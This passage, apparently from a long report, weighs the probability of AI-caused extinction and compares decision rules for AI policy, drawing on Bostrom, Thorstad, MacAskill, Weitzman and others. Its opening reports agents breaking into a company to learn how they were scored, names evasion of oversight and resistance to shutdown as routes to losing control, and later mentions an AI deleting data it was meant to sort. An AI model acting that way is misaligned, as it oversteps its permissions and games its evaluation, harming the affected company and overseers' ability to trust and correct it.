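The second row is the most important for the theory. Bostrom predicted that agents with very different goals would seek the same useful things, and Russell predicted that a machine pursuing a score would do whatever raised it. The agents broke into a company to find out how they were being scored, which fits both predictions. But aiming to do well on a test is very different from having a lasting goal of gaining power, and METR's finding isn't evidence that the agents had any goal beyond the test. OpenAI had also given them a hacking task, which made hacking a more natural solution than it would be for an agent booking flights.

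Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). *Alignment* means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. LEAP's experts finished answering in June, so their figures don't reflect any of this.

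### Systems that do as they are told

Most of the time, AI models do what people ask. They change course when users correct them mid-task, and developers routinely retrain models and withdraw old ones. Even on the message board, about 500 agents apparently took no part in the attack, although it is unclear from METR's totals whether they declined or never got that far. Obedience rarely makes the news, so someone who follows only the news will overestimate how often agents misbehave.

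This is strong evidence against the idea that training usually produces systems hostile to people. It is weaker evidence against extinction, for two reasons. First, if agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in a million goes badly wrong, there is still about one incident a day. Second, models that comply with being withdrawn today have usually had no realistic way to prevent it, so their compliance is little evidence of how a system that could prevent it would behave.

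The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published before the break-in, concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. Scribner says they would need much better long-term planning and more skill at hiding their actions, evading oversight, reaching real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The July agents briefly managed some of this, but they don't seem to have come close to combining all of these abilities.

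### A range and what would narrow it

One way to combine the evidence is to decide how much to trust each side of the 2023 study. A reader who gives the worried group's 20% a weight of one tenth, and the sceptics' 0.12% the rest, gets:

0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 0.12% ≈ 2.1%

The sceptics' exact number hardly affects the result, which would be 2% instead of 2.1% if they had said zero. A reader might think an incident like the July break-in was three times as likely under the worried group's view as under the sceptics'. The weight on the worried group's view would then rise from 10% to 25%, and the estimate to about 5%. If the incident was equally likely under both views, the estimate stays at 2.1%. These figures include collapse as well as extinction, so the probability of extinction alone should be somewhat lower.

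A careful reader could defend any probability from about 0.1% to 10% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. The broadest evidence best fits 1% to 3%. That is a little above what LEAP's forecasts imply, because forecasters have underestimated AI progress and the panel answered before the break-in. A reader who goes below 0.1% has to be more confident than the sceptics in the 2023 study, many of whom found their own estimates worryingly high. An estimate above 10% would exceed the probability that the median LEAP expert gave, even assuming rapid progress, for the death of a tenth of humanity. Hubinger puts the risk at more than 10% in a single decade. He may be right, but the surveys don't support him, so the case would have to come from evidence about AI systems and their training. The risk of losing control could be several times higher than any of these figures.

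Several observations would narrow the range. Figures near 0.1% would be hard to defend if independent testers found that AI systems could copy themselves, hide from their developers and resist shutdown without being told to, or if agents sought money or computing power for purposes that outlasted their tasks. If much more capable systems did none of this for a few years, that would count against 10%, provided that researchers could inspect the systems' internal workings well enough to rule out that they were only pretending to be safe.

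How governments respond matters too, since the two groups disagreed about it. LEAP's median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as restricting a first release, because Anthropic had already released the models.

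## How far the value of future generations decides the ranking

An extinction risk of 1% to 3% gives governments a reason to act even if only people now alive count. Bostrom argues that if future people count too, a tiny change in the risk would outweigh almost any other effect of a policy, because the future could hold 10^16 lives on his most cautious estimate. There are two objections to this argument even if future people matter. David Thorstad argues that a world in serious danger of extinction probably has a short future, so there are fewer future lives to save. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that policies can also change how good a long future is.

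### A dangerous world has a short future

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad assumes that every century of human life has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r. He also assumes that a policy can change only this century's risk. If humanity survives this century, it gains v, then has a chance of 1 − r of surviving the next century too, and so on. Surviving this century is therefore worth:

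v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r

At a risk of 20%, that is five centuries of human life. Now suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. A cut of one tenth, for example, would lower it from 20% to 18%. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r, so the policy is worth:

(f × r) × (v/r) = fv

If the same extinction risk returns every century, the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. Removing a tenth of it is worth a tenth of a century, whether the risk is 20% or 2%. Even a policy that removed all of this century's risk would be worth only one century.

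The gain is larger if life improves or the population grows. If the next century is worth 2v, the one after it 3v, and so on, surviving this century is worth v/r² and the policy is worth fv/r. No policy could then be worth more than v/r, which at a 20% risk is five times the value of the present century. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, as a multiple of the present century's value.

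| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| In proportion to time | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| With the square of time | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| With the cube of time | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth with the cube of time would require people to spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. Thorstad doubts that they would do this, or that they would start soon enough for it to matter much.

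Oddly, someone who thinks extinction is more likely in every century can have less reason to reduce the risk in this one. Suppose two officials agree that a licensing law would cut this century's extinction risk by one percentage point, but one believes the risk is 20% in every century and the other believes it is 2%. If every century is equally valuable, the first official should value the law at 0.05 centuries and the second at 0.5. The first has a tenth as much reason to support it because they think humanity would probably die out soon even if it survived this century.

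If the population stays at today's level and people live 100 years, a century holds about 8.2 billion lives. If the risk of extinction stays at 20% per century, extinction this century would mean the loss of about 41 billion lives on average. Counting future people therefore multiplies the loss by five, compared with more than a million under Bostrom's estimate.

### If the danger is temporary

Many people who worry about extinction think that humanity is passing through a *time of perils*, a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan. They expect the risk to stay high for a few centuries at most and then fall to a low level for good. If the danger lasts N centuries and the risk then falls to s, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth about:

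f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v/s

The first two terms give the extra chance of surviving this century. The third is the chance of surviving the remaining dangerous centuries, and the last is the value of the safe future. The formula leaves out a smaller gain, worth at most fv, from the dangerous centuries themselves. The next table includes this gain and again gives the value, in centuries, of cutting a 20% risk by one-tenth.

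| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 3 |

So the danger has to end soon, and the risk after that has to be very low. Thorstad compares a person who faces a 20% daily risk of death for one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would be wiser to enjoy the time left.

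A short period of danger also removes the odd result about pessimism. The formula peaks when r is 1/N, so a higher risk always makes a fractional cut more valuable if the danger ends with this century, but only up to a risk of 20% if it lasts five centuries.

Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting safety inconclusive. Some writers hope that humanity will become wiser, but they give few details. Others hope that settling other planets will protect people. Settlement would help against asteroids, but the philosopher Toby Ord puts all natural risks at one in 10,000 per century, compared with one in six for all risks combined. A few colonists on Mars would be very unlikely to stop a hostile superintelligence that controlled the Earth.

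Economic growth offers a better reason. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out that as people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more. A well-run society would therefore spend more and more on safety, and the yearly risk of extinction could rise at first and then fall towards zero. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the risk falls, because any constant yearly risk eventually brings extinction. If a risk of 0.2% a year halved every century, humanity would have about a 75% chance of surviving indefinitely.

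Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this model because it treated consumption as the source of the risk, whereas most people who fear extinction blame technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this version withstands his criticism. The model still relies on governments choosing good policies. The paper's case for faster progress is also weaker for AI than for many other technologies. Moving quickly through a dangerous period reduces the time people are exposed to the danger, but if the danger lies in a single step, such as launching a superintelligence, taking that step earlier does not make it safer.

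Superintelligence could end the period of danger, though Thorstad leaves this possibility aside as too complicated for his paper. To do so, it would have to prevent engineered pandemics, major wars and the creation of hostile AI systems, everywhere and for thousands of years, without its own goals changing. Cutting a 20% risk to 0.1% would mean removing 99.5% of the danger. Someone who thinks AI will remain an ordinary technology has no reason to expect it to make the world that safe, so doubts about superintelligence weaken the case for expecting a safe future as well as the case for fearing AI.

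However, one reader of Thorstad's online series on the subject replied that even a 5% credence in a later safe period would keep the value of prevention high, and the table supports this. If there is a 5% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.01%, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20% forever, a one-tenth cut is worth about eight centuries on average, almost all of which comes from the 5% chance. That average is 80 times what the cut would be worth if the danger were certain to continue.

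### Errors in published estimates

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that many estimates of the value of reducing existential risk are far too high. The first mistake is to confuse the risk over the whole future with the risk in one century. Bostrom multiplies 10^16 lives by a reduction in total risk of one in 100 million. But for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century must be below about two in a million, which is around 100,000 times lower than a risk of 20% per century.

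Thorstad calls Bostrom's claim misleading rather than false, because policies mostly affect the next few decades. At Bostrom's assumed population of a billion, the same reduction would be worth 50 lives instead of 100 million if it applied only to this century and each later century carried a 20% risk.

The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the benefits of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One of their three methods put the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When Thorstad assumes a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to $7,100 to $20,000. If the money protects only the present century, it rises to $35,000 to $100,000. He estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of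 dollars, so a government might still find the programme worth funding, even though a donor could save far more years of life with the same money elsewhere.

The third mistake is to assume that the population will be as large as the planet can support. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in South Korea they have only 1.1. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which the average settles at 1.66. In that case, only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even without a catastrophe. The projection extrapolates far into the future from a few decades of data, and it leaves out minds running on computers. Thorstad notes that programmers could design such minds to multiply, so most of the enormous estimates may depend on them.

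### Changing how good the future is

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi grant that the future matters enormously but reject Bostrom's rule, maxipok. They split the effect of a policy in two. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if people do avoid it. If b stands for doing nothing and x for the policy, the change in expected value is:

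(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

The first part is the policy's *existential impact*, its effect on the chance of catastrophe. The second, which Maxipok leaves out, is its *trajectory impact*, its effect on the value of survival.

In their example, small terrorist groups have biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the extinction risk this century from 1% to 0%. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and make authoritarian control permanent, which would lower the value of the future by 5% at all later times. If the future is worth 1 without this government:

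Existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

Trajectory impact: 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05

The world government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95, yet it is the better choice under maxipok. A larger future would not change which option has the higher expected value, because it would multiply the gain and the loss equally. A government that reduces the future's value by 5% raises expected value only if it removes an extinction risk of more than 5%. Putting all advanced AI under one authority to remove a 3% risk would therefore lower expected value if it permanently reduced the future's value by 5%. MacAskill and Assadi assume the 5% figure, and a real government would find it even harder to estimate than the extinction risk.

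Bostrom has replied that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. He has suggested that many reasonably good civilisations would gradually approach the best possible course. If so, the world government's faults would disappear over time, and the main task would be to ensure that a good civilisation exists at all.

MacAskill and Assadi answer that a civilisation could get stuck. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid hearing any argument that could change their mind. Different groups might also divide up the resources of space. If some used their share well and others badly, the future could achieve anywhere from none to all of its potential.

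They also consider whether value has an upper limit. If it does, a world of 100 billion free and happy people might already be close to the best possible, in which case most futures without a catastrophe would be about equally good. But they see no limit on how bad suffering can be, so policies could still make a great difference by preventing the worst futures.

Their objection depends on how long a policy's effects last. If the world government's harm lasted for only the first tenth of the future, it would reduce the total value by 0.5% instead of 5%. Expected value would then rise from 0.99 to 0.995, and the world government would be the better choice. MacAskill and Assadi think permanent effects are plausible because an AI system told to enforce a constitution could copy itself, store backups and check that its goals had not changed. They think some such arrangement is at least as likely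 to become permanent this century as humanity is to die out.

If superintelligence ends the time of perils by creating a system stable enough to keep humanity safe for thousands of years, that system could also preserve bad laws for just as long. Anyone who relies on this stability to argue that extinction risk is so important has to take the risk of lasting bad laws seriously too. MacAskill and Assadi therefore favour measures such as expiry dates for major international laws, a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and institutions that prevent any single company or country from dominating advanced AI.

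Their paper also shows why an impersonal case against human extinction must include a judgement about how valuable an AI civilisation would be. If extinction were the only event with permanent effects, an altruist would try to preserve any civilisation that began with humans, and AI systems that killed everyone might build such a civilisation. The death of 8.2 billion people would still be a terrible loss, but the argument from future lives would apply only if the AI civilisation were worth much less than the human one.

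### Waiting for the sake of future people

Bostrom's launch-timing model counts only people now alive. In its main example, where a 50% risk falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. Suppose that we add future people, whose lives have a total value of F. A successful launch secures that value, and a failed launch destroys it. So does extinction from any other cause during the wait. If p is the risk at launch, b the yearly risk of extinction from other causes and t the number of years of waiting, the new term is:

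F × e^(−bt) × (1 − p)

Waiting harms people now alive mainly because some of them die of ordinary causes in the meantime. These deaths don't reduce F, because new generations replace the old. If only future people counted, the rule would be the same as under maxipok, which is to wait as long as the launch risk falls faster than other dangers accumulate. If b is zero, another year of waiting always helps them. The table shows the best wait when present and future people both count. A weight of one means that all future lives together are worth as much as 1,400 more years of life for everyone now alive.

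| Weight of future people | No other extinction risk | Other risk of 0.1% a year | Other risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.4 years | 9.4 years | 9.4 years |
| 1 | 17 years | 16 years | 12 years |
| 10 | 39 years | 31 years | 16 years |
| 87,000 (Bostrom's 10^16 lives) | 151 years | 38 years | 17 years |

Even a weight of one on future generations nearly doubles the wait if other risks are low, and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to about 8% or 9%. Background risk limits how much larger weights lengthen the wait. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, raising the weight from 10 to 87,000 adds only seven years. At 1% a year, no weight justifies waiting much more than 17 years.

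The background risk includes any danger from AI systems that other developers build or release in the meantime. A pause that rivals ignored could therefore be worse for future generations than an early launch by a careful developer. The calculation also assumes that a successful launch ends the danger permanently. If a large risk returned every century, F would be much smaller, and the best wait would move back toward 9.4 years.

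### Views that give possible people less weight

Some philosophers think it is good to make existing people happier but neutral to create new happy people, because nobody loses anything by never being born. Others accept that future lives have value but hold that we owe more to people closer to us, as parents owe more to their own children. A third group limits how claims add up. They deny that the claims of a vast number of people, who would each gain a minute chance of existing, could together outweigh the strong claim of a patient who needs a medicine now. Some also put present duties first, such as repairing past injustices.

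Person-affecting views face the *non-identity problem*. Policies influence who meets whom and when they have children, so two AI policies would eventually lead to entirely different populations. Suppose a careless policy leaves the people of 2200 poor and under constant surveillance. Those people would never have existed under a better policy, so the careless one has not made any of them worse off. "Narrow" person-affecting views therefore struggle to explain what is wrong with the careless policy. "Wide" views can compare these people with the happier ones who would have lived instead. In *A non-identity dilemma for person-affecting views*, Thornley argues that each kind of view must accept one of three unattractive conclusions, and that governments should probably do more to prevent extinction this century.

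The view taken of future generations' value changes some policy rankings and not others. The next table uses a weighted sum to rank the invented halt, licensing law and light rules from earlier. It also compares a law that lowers extinction risk by one in 100 million with a medicine that saves 50 million people. The last column uses Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives and a background risk of 0.1% a year.

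| Choice | Only existing people count | Future people count, but a 20% risk returns every century | Future people count, and the danger soon ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt, licensing or light rules | Light rules | Halt | Halt |
| The law or the medicine | Medicine | Medicine | Law |
| When to launch, starting from a 50% risk | After 9.4 years | Somewhat later | After 38 years |

The most effective spending on AI safety would pass in every column, because saving people alive today is enough to justify it. The world government's rank doesn't depend on the column either, as long as its 5% harm falls on present and future people alike.

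The halt becomes the best of the three policies if future people together count for only a little over half as much as everyone now alive. The law ranks above the medicine only if at least 5 × 10^15 lives are at stake, about 600,000 times the present population. Someone who accepted Bostrom's estimate but gave each future life 1% of the weight of a present one would therefore choose the halt in the first case and the medicine over the law in the second.

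## Which decision rule suits small or unknown probabilities

The law in the second choice lowers extinction risk by one in 100 million. It almost certainly makes no difference to humanity's survival, and 50 million people die because it blocks the medicine. A government that ranks the law first is relying entirely on expected value, under which a large enough benefit makes up for any probability above zero, however small. Philosophers call this implication *fanaticism*, and many think a good decision rule must avoid it. A separate problem is that expected value cannot be calculated when nobody knows the probability.

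### Pascal's mugging

The best-known illustration is a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and offers to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the mugger can and will do this. The wallet's contents are worth one happy day to him, and the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days in return:

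10^18 days × 10^-16 = 100 days

Pascal would give up one day for an average gain of 100 days, and he hands over his wallet because he sees no flaw in the mathematics.

The weakest step in the Pascal's mugging argument is that Pascal assigns the same probability to any promise the mugger makes, regardless of its size. Earlier in the conversation, he more sensibly gave the mugger one chance in 1,000 of repaying ten times the money and a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times. *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives American officials similar advice. On some plausible models, a claim loses credibility faster than its promised benefit grows, so bigger promises have a lower expected value. An official who hears that a project will save billions of lives should suspect a mistake in the analysis.

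This answer works well against a stranger who makes up a number, but less well against the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, who relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and on tiny but realistic chances that an everyday action will affect it. Bostrom's 10^16 future lives also come from a calculation of how long the Earth will stay habitable. That calculation may be wrong, but a large result alone doesn't show that.

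### Wilkinson's defence

Some philosophers accept fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000. One charity would certainly prevent a death from malaria with the money. The other does research that has a tiny chance of letting infinitely many happy minds exist in the far future. The research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is one in 10^100. Wilkinson finds this counterintuitive, but he argues that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people refused to pay anything to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

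These experiments are more useful to people who worry about AI than to defenders of fanaticism. They show that people wrongly ignore risks of 1%, about the size of the extinction risk in question, but not that it is wrong to ignore one chance in 10^100.

Wilkinson also answers the objection that people live only once. A gambler who takes the same bet thousands of times can expect roughly its average result, but nobody lives long enough to average out bets that almost never win. Wilkinson accepts that this objection has some force for choices about one's own life, but he argues that moral choices are different because many people make them, and across all those people the long shots will sometimes succeed. This reply works for donors to thousands of unrelated projects but less well for extinction, because humanity has only one future and every policy to protect it is a bet on the same event.

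His better arguments concern what people must accept if they reject fanaticism. For example, the right choice today could depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt, even though nothing anyone does now can change that.

### What the alternatives cost

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how reasonable choices can lead to a fanatical one. A dying man has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, and the man accepts. The devil keeps offering swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting anything, and he dies that night.

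To avoid this result, the man must either refuse one of the exchanges, though each seems excellent, or deny that a series of improvements makes him better off. Beckstead and Thomas examine the main options and find serious problems with all of them.

| Response | Cost |
|---|---|
| Accept the long shots | Any chance of an infinite reward, however small, beats every finite reward |
| Set an upper limit on value | Helping people now may count for almost nothing if enough good has already happened elsewhere |
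| Ignore very small probabilities | A chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one |
| Deny that improvements add up | A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C |

An upper limit on value doesn't rule out every bet on a tiny probability. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the past was secretly horrible. If the past was good, the world is already near the limit, so a benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. The utopians might then do better to help a few people in a way that works only if the past was horrible.

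A threshold is the option governments are most likely to use. According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies treat small, uncertain risks of disaster as zero. But the result can depend on whether officials judge measures separately or together. Suppose a government ignores any change in extinction risk smaller than one in a million, and its experts propose 1,000 safety measures that would each lower the risk by half that amount. All 1,000 would fail if judged separately, even though together they would lower the risk by 0.05 percentage points and save an expected 4.1 million people now alive. Officials who use a threshold should therefore apply it to whole programmes.

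Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism. That may be right, but a government still doesn't have to follow expected value in every decision. Many of the paradoxes about fanaticism arise only when the prizes are far larger than anything at stake in AI policy, so a rule that gives a strange answer about 10^80 lives can still be a good one for choosing between licensing and a moratorium.

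### Why several per cent is different

The broadest evidence suggests a 1% to 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Nobody would call passengers fanatical for refusing to board an aircraft with a 2% chance of crashing. It is therefore not fanatical for governments to take extinction risk seriously, unless they have grounds for a far lower estimate.

A policy's rank, however, depends on how much it changes the risk. A treaty between the leading AI powers might lower a 2% risk to 1%, while a single research grant might lower it to 1.999999%. The grant would reduce the risk by one in 100 million, the same figure as in the comparison between the law and the medicine.

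Whether such a small change leads to fanaticism depends on whose lives count. If only the 8.2 billion people now alive count, a chance of less than one in 8.2 billion of preventing extinction is worth less than saving one person for certain, so expected value gives moderate answers without any special rule for small probabilities. If the future lives Bostrom describes count too, almost any project with some connection to extinction ranks above a hospital.

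Phillips-Robins considers a choice between an air pollution programme that is very likely to save a few thousand lives and research with a tiny chance of stopping terrorists from developing a weapon that would end humanity. He would have officials calculate the expected value of each, but a tiny probability of an enormous benefit would not be enough to justify the research. It would also need a convincing explanation, in words, of how it would work. Officials would still have to judge whether the explanation is convincing, but critics could examine it.

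### When the expected loss is infinite

The economist Martin Weitzman identified another way for extreme outcomes to dominate a calculation. He was writing about climate change, but his argument applies to any danger that nobody has experienced. It depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they become worse. Heights have a *thin tail*, meaning that extreme cases soon become almost impossible, so nobody is 12 feet tall. Changes in share prices have a *fat tail*. Phillips-Robins notes that the largest monthly fall in American share prices between 1871 and 2021 was 26.4%. If the changes had followed a bell curve with the same average and spread, the largest fall would have been about 15%.

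The argument of Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, which economists call the *dismal theorem*, has four steps:

1. People have to estimate how widely outcomes can vary from a limited number of observations, and these include few or no disasters.
2. Because they are unsure of the true spread, they have to average over many possible spreads, including very wide ones. The average has a fat tail even if the true distribution has a thin one.
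3. In the standard economic model, a loss hurts more when people have less to live on, and the harm grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero.
4. In a fat tail, probabilities fall too slowly to offset this growing harm, so the expected loss is infinite.

Suppose each disaster on a list is ten times as bad as the one before. If each is also 100 times less likely, it adds only a tenth as much to the expected loss as the one before, and the total approaches a finite limit. If each is only five times less likely, it adds twice as much, and the total grows without limit.

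In Weitzman's model, people would give up an infinite amount today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. He concludes that vague probabilities of disaster are harder to ignore than precise ones. Narayanan and Kapoor draw nearly the opposite lesson from vague probabilities of extinction, because they ask when a government may restrict people's freedom.

The economist William Nordhaus accepts that extreme events can matter enormously but denies that they usually make cost-benefit analysis impossible. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he shows that a fat tail makes the analysis impossible only if it is very fat or people are extremely averse to risk. He also finds it unrealistic to assume that the harm has no limit. If it had none, the world would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10^1,000,000.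 Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them would cost too much.

Nordhaus's other objection is that the theorem doesn't include policies. An infinite expected loss affects the choice between policies only if some policy can reduce it. If an asteroid could cause an infinite expected loss but nobody could stop it, that loss would be the same under every policy.

Weitzman did not think society should spend everything it has on preventing disaster. He made the expected loss finite by putting a price on the survival of civilisation, much as governments put a price on a statistical life. How much society should spend then depends heavily on that price. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particulars.

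For AI policy, the infinity disappears because extinction is a finite loss. The second step still matters because averaging lets a small chance that the risk is high outweigh a much more likely low estimate, as in Ord and colleagues' argument about flawed analyses.

### Several catastrophes at once

Even when losses are finite, analysing one danger at a time can lead to the wrong decision. The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a society facing several possible catastrophes should sometimes not try to prevent some of them, even if preventing each would be worth the cost on its own. Each prevention programme makes people poorer, so paying for the next one hurts them more.

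Suppose there are ten threats. People would give up 12% of their income to remove any one of them, and removing each costs 10% of whatever income they have left. Removing any one threat passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but paying to remove all ten would leave people with only 35% of their income. If an extra dollar is worth four times as much to someone half as rich, Martin and Pindyck's basic model implies that society should remove just two, and that removing all ten would be worse than removing none.

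Efforts to reduce AI risk compete for money with efforts to prevent pandemics and nuclear war, so a model like Jones's, in which AI is the only danger, can overestimate how much to spend on AI risk. The problem is serious only when programmes take a large share of income. Shulman and Thornley's ten-year programme covers all three dangers for well under 1% of American GDP, so spending on one hardly changes the value of spending on the others. A long moratorium on AI could cost far more, and a government would have to consider what else it could no longer afford.

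### Maximin and unknown probabilities

All of these calculations need a probability. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can describe the outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Maximin still works because it compares only each choice's worst outcome. Suppose one choice leads either to $100 or to being shot, and another leads either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely any of these is, most people would take the second.

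The philosopher John Rawls thought maximin made sense when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about what they could gain above the safe option's minimum, and face outcomes they can hardly accept under the other options. Extinction clearly meets the last condition. The condition about gains is the hardest for AI policy to meet, because people care a great deal about cures for their diseases. It would be easier to meet if Russell is right that specialised tools can provide most of those benefits.

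Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it will probably make people worse off. But Sunstein, a legal scholar, finds it attractive in four situations:

- the worst outcomes are very bad and not improbable;
- they are highly improbable, but so bad that expected value still favours preventing them;
- the tail is fat, so that very bad outcomes are more likely than merely bad ones;
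- officials face Knightian uncertainty.

In the first two situations, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already recommend prevention, so maximin adds little. It has a distinct role mainly when tails are fat or probabilities are unknown. Even then, Sunstein sees a difficulty if removing a danger would be very expensive or would give up very large gains. He warns that a new technology may offer "miracles", which have a low or unknown probability and an extraordinarily high payoff, and which may be a mirror image of the worst cases. If officials may restrict AI because of a catastrophe of unknown probability, they can't dismiss a cure for ageing on the grounds that its probability is also unknown.

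Some economists deny that officials ever face Knightian uncertainty. Phillips-Robins agrees, arguing that officials can decline a bet but can't avoid making a decision, so whatever they choose implies a probability. His opponents reply that a number inferred from someone's choices may be worthless. The philosopher Jon Elster gives the example of a political scientist who, if pressed, would give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, even though nobody would act on that number.

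AI falls between these positions. Nobody can justify a precise probability of extinction, but the evidence gives rough limits of 0.1% and 10%. Maximin doesn't use those limits, so it would recommend the same policy if the upper limit were 0.001%.

### Precaution in law

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the legal scholar Matthew Tokson argues that when a technology creates a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should follow maximin, which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst outcome. He is replying to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that extinction estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. Tokson points out that governments have acted on climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without exact probabilities. He adds that if governments could never restrict freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject,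 a large share of existing law would be invalid.

Tokson also argues that people can estimate the risk from precedents, such as computers beating people at chess and Go, an AI system deleting data it was supposed to sort, and humans driving many less capable species to extinction. He suggests estimating the probability of each step and multiplying them. But this weakens his case for maximin, because anyone with a usable probability can calculate an expected value, which also counts the benefits. He also overstates the evidence when he says that most AI experts see at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. In the largest survey, that was true only for some wordings of the question.

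His argument is more convincing as a reply to people who would do nothing until the numbers improve. Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which refused to discuss terrorist attacks in its environmental reviews of nuclear facilities because it couldn't quantify the risk. Farber calls a policy of ignoring all unquantified harms "literally a recipe for disaster".

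Phillips-Robins, who also wants governments to do more about catastrophes, rejects maximin. He imagines a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives but has a 0.001% chance of a hidden defect that harms millions. Maximin would forbid the drug. Maximin also gives no clear answer when there are dangers on both sides, as with AI, which might destroy humanity or help stop the next pandemic. And like Bostrom, he points out that no policy rules out the worst case, so officials can't use maximin to decide which precautions to take or how much to spend on them.

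Farber proposes a compromise that he calls the α-precautionary principle. Officials identify the best and worst outcomes that are plausible enough to consider, then decide how much weight to give each. If α is the weight on the worst outcome, a policy scores:

α × worst outcome + (1 − α) × best outcome

When α is 1, this rule is the same as maximin. A lower α gives some weight to the miracles Sunstein describes. Farber likes that politicians and voters can understand the choice of α as one between optimism and pessimism, which a technical model might hide.

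### Minimax regret

*Minimax regret* is another rule that needs no probabilities. A policy's regret is the difference between its result and the best result any available policy would have achieved in the same circumstances. The rule selects the policy whose largest possible regret is smallest. Someone who carries a light umbrella on a cloudy day is roughly following it. They may carry it for nothing or get slightly wet, but they avoid both getting soaked and wearing heavy waterproofs in the sun.

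Maximin ranks policies only by their worst possible outcomes. Minimax regret also counts the gains people miss by being too careful, so it often favours a policy between the extremes.

### Three policies in two worlds

An example with invented numbers shows how these rules differ. Suppose a government doesn't know whether advanced AI is nearly harmless or very dangerous. It can license developers, impose a long moratorium, or deal first with present harms such as fraud and unsafe medical software. The population is 8 billion, the period is 20 years, and effects other than extinction are measured in millions of lives.

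| Policy | Other effects | Extinction risk if AI is nearly harmless | Extinction risk if AI is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | +20 | 0.01% | 10% |
| Licensing | −10 | 0.005% | 6% |
| Long moratorium | −200 | 0.005% | 3% |

Each policy's score is its other effects minus the expected deaths from extinction. For present harms first in the high-risk world, this is:

20 − 10% × 8,000 = −780

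The next table shows all the scores, along with the expected values for a government that thinks there is a 5% chance it is in the high-risk world.

| Policy | Low-risk world | High-risk world | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present harms first | 19.2 | −780 | −20.8 | 340 |
| Licensing | −10.4 | −490 | −34.4 | 50 |
| Long moratorium | −200.4 | −440 | −212.4 | 219.6 |

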